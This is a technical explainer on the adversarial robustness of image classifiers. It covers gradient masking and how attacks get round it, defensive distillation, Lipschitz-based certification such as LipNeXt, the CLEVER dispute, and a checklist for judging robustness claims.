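RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack at 4/255 as its standard for ImageNet. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues evaluated several of its adversarially trained networks on 10,000 validation images. The best was a Swin-L, a larger version of their own network, which reached 59.6% robust accuracy and 78.5% clean accuracy. Newer adversarially trained networks may do much better.

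Their best penalised network, a Swin-B, reached 52.5%, seven points less than a larger, adversarially trained network. About half of this gap is due to size, since adversarial training gave 56.1% in a Swin-B. Architecture matters even more. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the leaderboard reached 35.0%, more than 17 points below the penalised Swin-B. We therefore learn little about the training methods by comparing a penalty in one architecture with adversarial training in another.

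The penalty is attractive mainly when training time is limited and the network is smooth. With enough computing power, adversarial training still produced the more robust ImageNet network, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Even the Swin-L was 19 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, although the attack changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels out of 255.

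## When the Jacobian at one point misleads

Multiplying every entry of W₂ in the worked example by 10 leaves the network's prediction at every input unchanged, and the decision boundary is still 0.318 away from x. The logits at (1, 1) become (10, 40), and the spectral norm of J rises from 7 to 70, so by this measure the network is ten times as sensitive. But the probability of class 1 falls to e⁻³⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian falls from 0.60 to about 10⁻¹¹, which makes the network about 50 billion times less sensitive by that measure.

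### How large logits hide the gradient

Rescaling does not move the boundary, but it can stop an attack that follows the loss gradient. With the factor of 10, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of class 2 to exactly 1. If class 2 is correct, the computed loss gradient then omits the contribution of J's second row and points along (−2, 3) instead of (−8, 5). The boundary is 0.349 away in that direction, instead of 0.318. With a factor of 35, the probability of class 1 is e⁻¹⁰⁵, which rounds to zero, so the whole loss gradient is zero and the attack stays at x. An attacker can avoid both problems by following the difference between two logits, or by dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax.

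Nicolas Papernot and four colleagues took tiny derivatives as a sign of robustness in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Their method, defensive distillation, trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T. The network's output probabilities then serve as labels for a second network of the same design, trained at the same temperature. At test time, T is 1. The method shrank the derivatives by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Against an attack that changes a limited number of pixels, it also cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

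They argued that a larger T makes every entry of the probability Jacobian smaller for given logits, and that the weights preserve this lower sensitivity when T returns to 1. But to reach a low loss at temperature T, the network has to make the logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST with T = 100. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

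Logits that large can make the derivatives tiny without making the network more robust. When a two-class network is confident, the factor p(1 − p) in its probability Jacobian is about e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin between the two logits, so a margin of 69 gives a factor of about 10⁻³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner changed the attack to divide the logits by T before the softmax, and made two smaller changes. The modified attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of the digits to a chosen wrong class, altering 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. The comparison gives no sign that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker either, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

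### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and defeated the seventh partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

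They trace the masked gradients to three causes and give a way round each:

| Cause | Effect on the gradient | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Zero, missing or wrong | Keep the step in the forward pass, but use a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
| Random changes to the image or network at test time | Different on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
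| A long loop of calculations, such as one that cleans up the image | Vanishes or explodes | Search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged |

The substitution in the backward pass is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the network in the worked example first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. Its Jacobian at (1, 1) is then zero. But rounding barely changes the inputs, so an attacker can treat it as the identity in the backward pass and recover the original J. The earlier step to the boundary, to (0.73, 1.17), still works because this point rounds to (0.7, 1.2), where the logits are 2.2 and 1.8 and the network predicts class 1.

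The training method can also cause masking, without any special layer. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a class at random according to its own probabilities, or sometimes regardless of them in order to explore, and training reinforces correct picks. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered clean accuracy by only two or three points.

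The loss gradients of these networks were smaller than usual, and their directions were unstable. The networks would look robust on a plot of gradient norms. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary network with the same architecture still fooled them, so the adversarial regions were still there.

Combining the method with adversarial training raised accuracy under a stronger version of PGD to 36.3%, from 24.9% with adversarial training alone. Part of that gain could come from gradient masking, since the attack follows gradients. Zou and colleagues report that the combination was also the most robust against attacks that use another network's gradients or no gradients at all, which is better evidence of real robustness.

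### Steps that leave the linear region

Even an accurate J with a sensible scale describes the network only close to x. In the example, J is constant up to a distance of 0.447, which happens to be farther than the boundary, but in other networks J can change before the boundary. If we add a fourth hidden unit, ReLU(x₂ − 1.05), and connect it to the class-1 logit with a weight of 100, the new unit is off at (1, 1). The logits, the margin and every entry of J therefore stay the same there, and the first-order distance is still 0.318.

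The true distance is now 0.076. Once x₂ passes 1.05, the gap between the logits falls by 105 per unit of x₂ instead of 5, and the prediction changes at about (0.994, 1.076). No measurement at x alone could distinguish the two networks. They are also equally robust at x under the theorem of Walker and colleagues on maximum local robustness, because it concerns only the linearised classifier there.

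Smooth networks have no boundaries between regions, but curvature has a similar effect. A bound from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, takes it into account. Write γ for the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, b for the length of their row difference at x, and a for the largest curvature of the gap in a neighbourhood of x. A step of length t within that neighbourhood leaves a gap of at least γ − bt − at²/2, so the prediction cannot change to that rival before

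t = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

For a smooth network with the example's values, γ = 3 and b = 9.43, this distance is 0.277 if the curvature is at most 10 and 0.168 if the curvature is at most 100. The distance approaches its first-order value, 0.318, as the curvature bound goes to zero.

### Guarantees from a Lipschitz constant

A guarantee therefore needs a limit on J throughout a neighbourhood. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves the earlier bound in four steps. Let w(y) be the difference between the predicted class's row and a rival class's row of the Jacobian at the point y.

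1. Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The change in the gap is the average of w(y)·δ over the points y on the line.
2. At each point, w(y)·δ is at most the dual norm of w(y) times the norm of δ.
3. If the whole line lies in a ball of radius R around x, the change is at most the norm of δ times the largest dual norm of w in the ball.
4. The prediction can change to the rival only if this product is at least the gap at x. The distance to the rival is therefore at least the gap divided by the largest dual norm, or at least R if that is smaller.

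The smallest result across all rivals is a guarantee against every one of them. The argument holds for any R, so we can choose the R that gives the best guarantee. The table lists this best guarantee for the original example and for the version with the extra unit.

| Radius R | Original: largest row difference | Original: guarantee | Extra unit: largest row difference | Extra unit: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
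| 0.05 | 9.43 | 0.05 | 9.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.43 | 0.1 | 105.3 | 0.028 |
| 0.4 | 9.43 | 0.318 | 105.3 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 11.66 | 0.257 | 106.5 | 0.028 |

The guarantee cannot exceed the ball's radius, but a large ball may include steep regions that do not matter. The best radius gives the exact distance for the original network. For the modified network, the best guarantee is 0.05, about two-thirds of the true distance of 0.076.

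The theorem assumes a differentiable network, though a later extension covers ReLU. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound the row difference by finding the range of each unit's slope over the ball. A unit's pre-activation can change by at most R times the length of its row of weights. In the example with R = 0.4, the third unit's pre-activation stays below −1 + 0.4·√5 ≈ −0.11, so the unit stays off. The other two units stay on, and the bound is exact. With more layers, the bound requires a separate calculation for almost every path through the network, and the amount of computation grows rapidly.

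Many other methods use the simpler rule that Sokolić and colleagues applied to training images: the prediction cannot change within a distance of margin/(√2·L), where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of logits. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for other norms; for the ∞-norm, the √2 becomes 2. The example's global constant in that norm is 11, so the rule guarantees a distance of 3/22 ≈ 0.136, although the true distance is 0.231.

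The next table compares the simpler rule with the use of row differences, for Euclidean distance and the original three-unit network:

| Source of the bound | margin/(√2·L) | Row differences |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Exact maximum over all inputs | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Exact maximum within 0.4 of x | 0.303 | 0.318 |

The simpler rule loses about 5% here because it assumes that a step stretched by the maximum amount can also move the two logits equally far in opposite directions. Replacing the global constant with the local one gains much more, about 24%.

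The difference between local and global bounds can be far larger in trained networks. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat around each class and change sharply in between. These sharp transitions would make its global Lipschitz constant large, even though they lie far from any image. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

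### Exact local constants for ReLU networks

For small ReLU networks, Jordan and Dimakis's method finds the exact maximum gradient norm over a box or similar region. They write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit gets a variable that must be 1 if its pre-activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. Further constraints reproduce the backward pass, using these variables as the ReLU slopes. A standard solver then searches the on/off patterns that occur in the region for the one that gives the largest norm.

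Before the search, the program computes the range of every pre-activation. Suppose each input of the example may change by up to 0.4. The pre-activations then lie in 3 ± 1.2, 2 ± 1.6 and −1 ± 1.2, so only the third unit can switch. The row difference is (8, −5) with that unit off, which has 1-norm 13, and (10, −6) with it on, which has 1-norm 16. The local constant of the gap in the ∞-norm is the larger of these, 16.

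With k undecided units, a solver can face 2^k cases. It usually rules out most of them without checking each one, but the hardness result from the first section means that no method can do this quickly for every network. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to the largest image classifiers, but they value it partly as a reference for measuring the error of faster estimates.

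Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound on the constant with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, and give a test that can confirm that the bound is exact. The computation becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input. For the worked example, a network matching it within 0.4 of x would need no ReLUs, since no unit switches there.

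### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Another approach is to design the network so that even the product of the layer norms is a useful bound. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the prediction provably cannot change within a distance of margin/√2, which is called a certified radius. Computing this radius takes a single forward pass.

Rescaling an ordinary network to meet this condition does not improve its certified radius. Dividing W₁ by √15 and W₂ by √6 brings both layer norms in the example down to 1, but it also reduces the margin from 3 to 0.316, so the certified radius stays at 0.224. The network has to learn large margins while being trained under the constraint. One suitable loss is zero when the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least √2·ε, where ε is the desired radius, and otherwise equals the shortfall.

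The product of layer norms is usually too large because each layer shrinks some of the directions that earlier layers stretched. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction by exactly 1, so a product of orthogonal matrices loses nothing. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such weights:

- Add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
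- Compute W from unconstrained parameters by a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- Start with an orthogonal W and choose each training step so that it stays orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds on the last method. Its networks replace ReLU, which discards negative values, with a function that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The function's slopes are all 1 or −1, so it preserves the length of the vector in the backward pass. The networks mix information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels horizontally or vertically instead of using convolutions, and these shifts also preserve length.

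The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a convolutional design from 2025. Neither was trained on synthetic images. The last three columns give certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same under any perturbation within the stated Euclidean radius.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
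| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given | not given |

The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 had 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. Larger networks did not always have higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one LipNeXt had lower clean accuracy (81.5%) but higher certified accuracy at the largest radius (45.9%) than a LipNeXt four times its size. With synthetic images in the training set, the largest version reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at that radius.

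These radii are much smaller than the attacks in the previous section. Changing every input of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, or 43 times the radius of 36/255. A perturbation of size 36/255 spread evenly over the image would change each input by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The certified figures are therefore not comparable with the AutoAttack figures for the penalised and adversarially trained networks.

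A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same wrong prediction for nearby images.

The approach does not yet work well for transformers. An attention layer multiplies its input vectors by each other to compute how much weight each one gets, so its Jacobian grows without limit as the inputs grow, and the layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Alternative attention layers with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

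Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. A clear majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation within a certain radius changes this prediction. However, each prediction takes many forward passes.

### The dispute over CLEVER

For a large network without a built-in bound, one might estimate the local Lipschitz constant by sampling. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a score called CLEVER that does this for Hein and Andriushchenko's formula. For one image and one rival class:

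1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, compute the norm of the row difference at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is the form that extreme value theory predicts for the maxima of many samples with a finite upper limit.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate of the local constant, and divide the gap by it. The score cannot exceed the radius of the ball.

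This takes 512,000 gradient evaluations but is feasible even for ImageNet networks. The score uses logits, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change it.

A true lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example cannot exceed the length of a successful attack's perturbation. With randomly chosen target classes, the score exceeded the length of a Carlini–Wagner perturbation for 2% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 23% on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but every score that exceeded the perturbation's length was still wrong as a lower bound. When the score is below that length, the comparison doesn't show whether the score is a valid lower bound.

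*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how the method can fail completely. Suppose a fragile network's input first passes through a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. The gradient is then zero at almost every point, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER gives the same score as it would for a constant network. The theory behind the score requires a Lipschitz function, which a staircase is not. But replacing each jump with a steep ramp meets that condition, and narrow enough ramps make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small.

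His other objections concern ordinary networks. Rounding on a computer turns every function into a kind of staircase, and sigmoid units can saturate until their computed slope is exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not establish one.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for people who can see inside the network. Such people know about the staircase and can use BPDA to replace it with the identity in the backward pass. Weng and colleagues tested this with two such steps in front of a 121-layer ImageNet network, one that reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. Masking the gradients did not raise the average CLEVER score for the class the network ranked second,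 which fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with the colour reduction and to 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The reply also argues that using logits avoids saturation and that sampling many points helps to escape small areas of masked gradients. Logits avoid saturation in the softmax, but not in the sigmoid units deeper in the network that Goodfellow had mentioned. BPDA helps only when the user knows which step to replace. The reply deals well with a known staircase, but not with silent failures or the difference between an estimate and a bound.

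Sampling has a further weakness in high dimensions, even with perfect gradients. An MNIST network might have a steep unit, like the fourth one added to the example, that switches on when one pixel changes by half the ball's radius. In 784 dimensions, fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ random points in the ball change a given pixel that much. CLEVER would never sample the steep region, and a distribution fitted to the points it did sample would contain no information about it. An attacker could still reach the region in a single step by changing that one pixel.

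### Judging a claim based on Jacobian norms

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against this, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because the signs do not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring the degree of masking rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. The checks below include the five signs and can expose a weak claim, but only the last can establish a guarantee.

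1. Find out exactly what the norm measures: the derivative of the logits, the probabilities or the loss, in which norm, and on which pixel scale. The perturbation size must use the same input norm and scale.

2. Compare the Jacobian with the margin. For each test image, divide the gap to every rival class by the dual norm of the row difference and keep the smallest result. Look at the spread as well as the average, because an average can hide many fragile images. Then multiply the logits by 10. If the claimed robustness changes, it depends on the network's confidence and not only on its decisions.

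3. Try attacks that do not use the network's gradients. These include a random search over 100,000 or more nearby points, an attack that only queries the outputs, and adversarial examples made for another network. If any of them succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradients are misleading. It is also a warning sign if a one-step attack does better than one with many steps.

4. Increase the size of the perturbation. The attack should succeed more often as the limit grows, and always when there is no limit. With pixels from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can then do better than giving every image the same label. If measured accuracy is still higher than that, the attack is failing.

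5. Compute a certified bound where this is feasible. For a small ReLU network, an exact local constant may be within reach, while a large one usually needs a design with a built-in bound or randomised smoothing. The accuracy under the strongest attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the certified accuracy for the same norm and radius is a lower limit. A sampled estimate such as CLEVER cannot serve as the lower limit.
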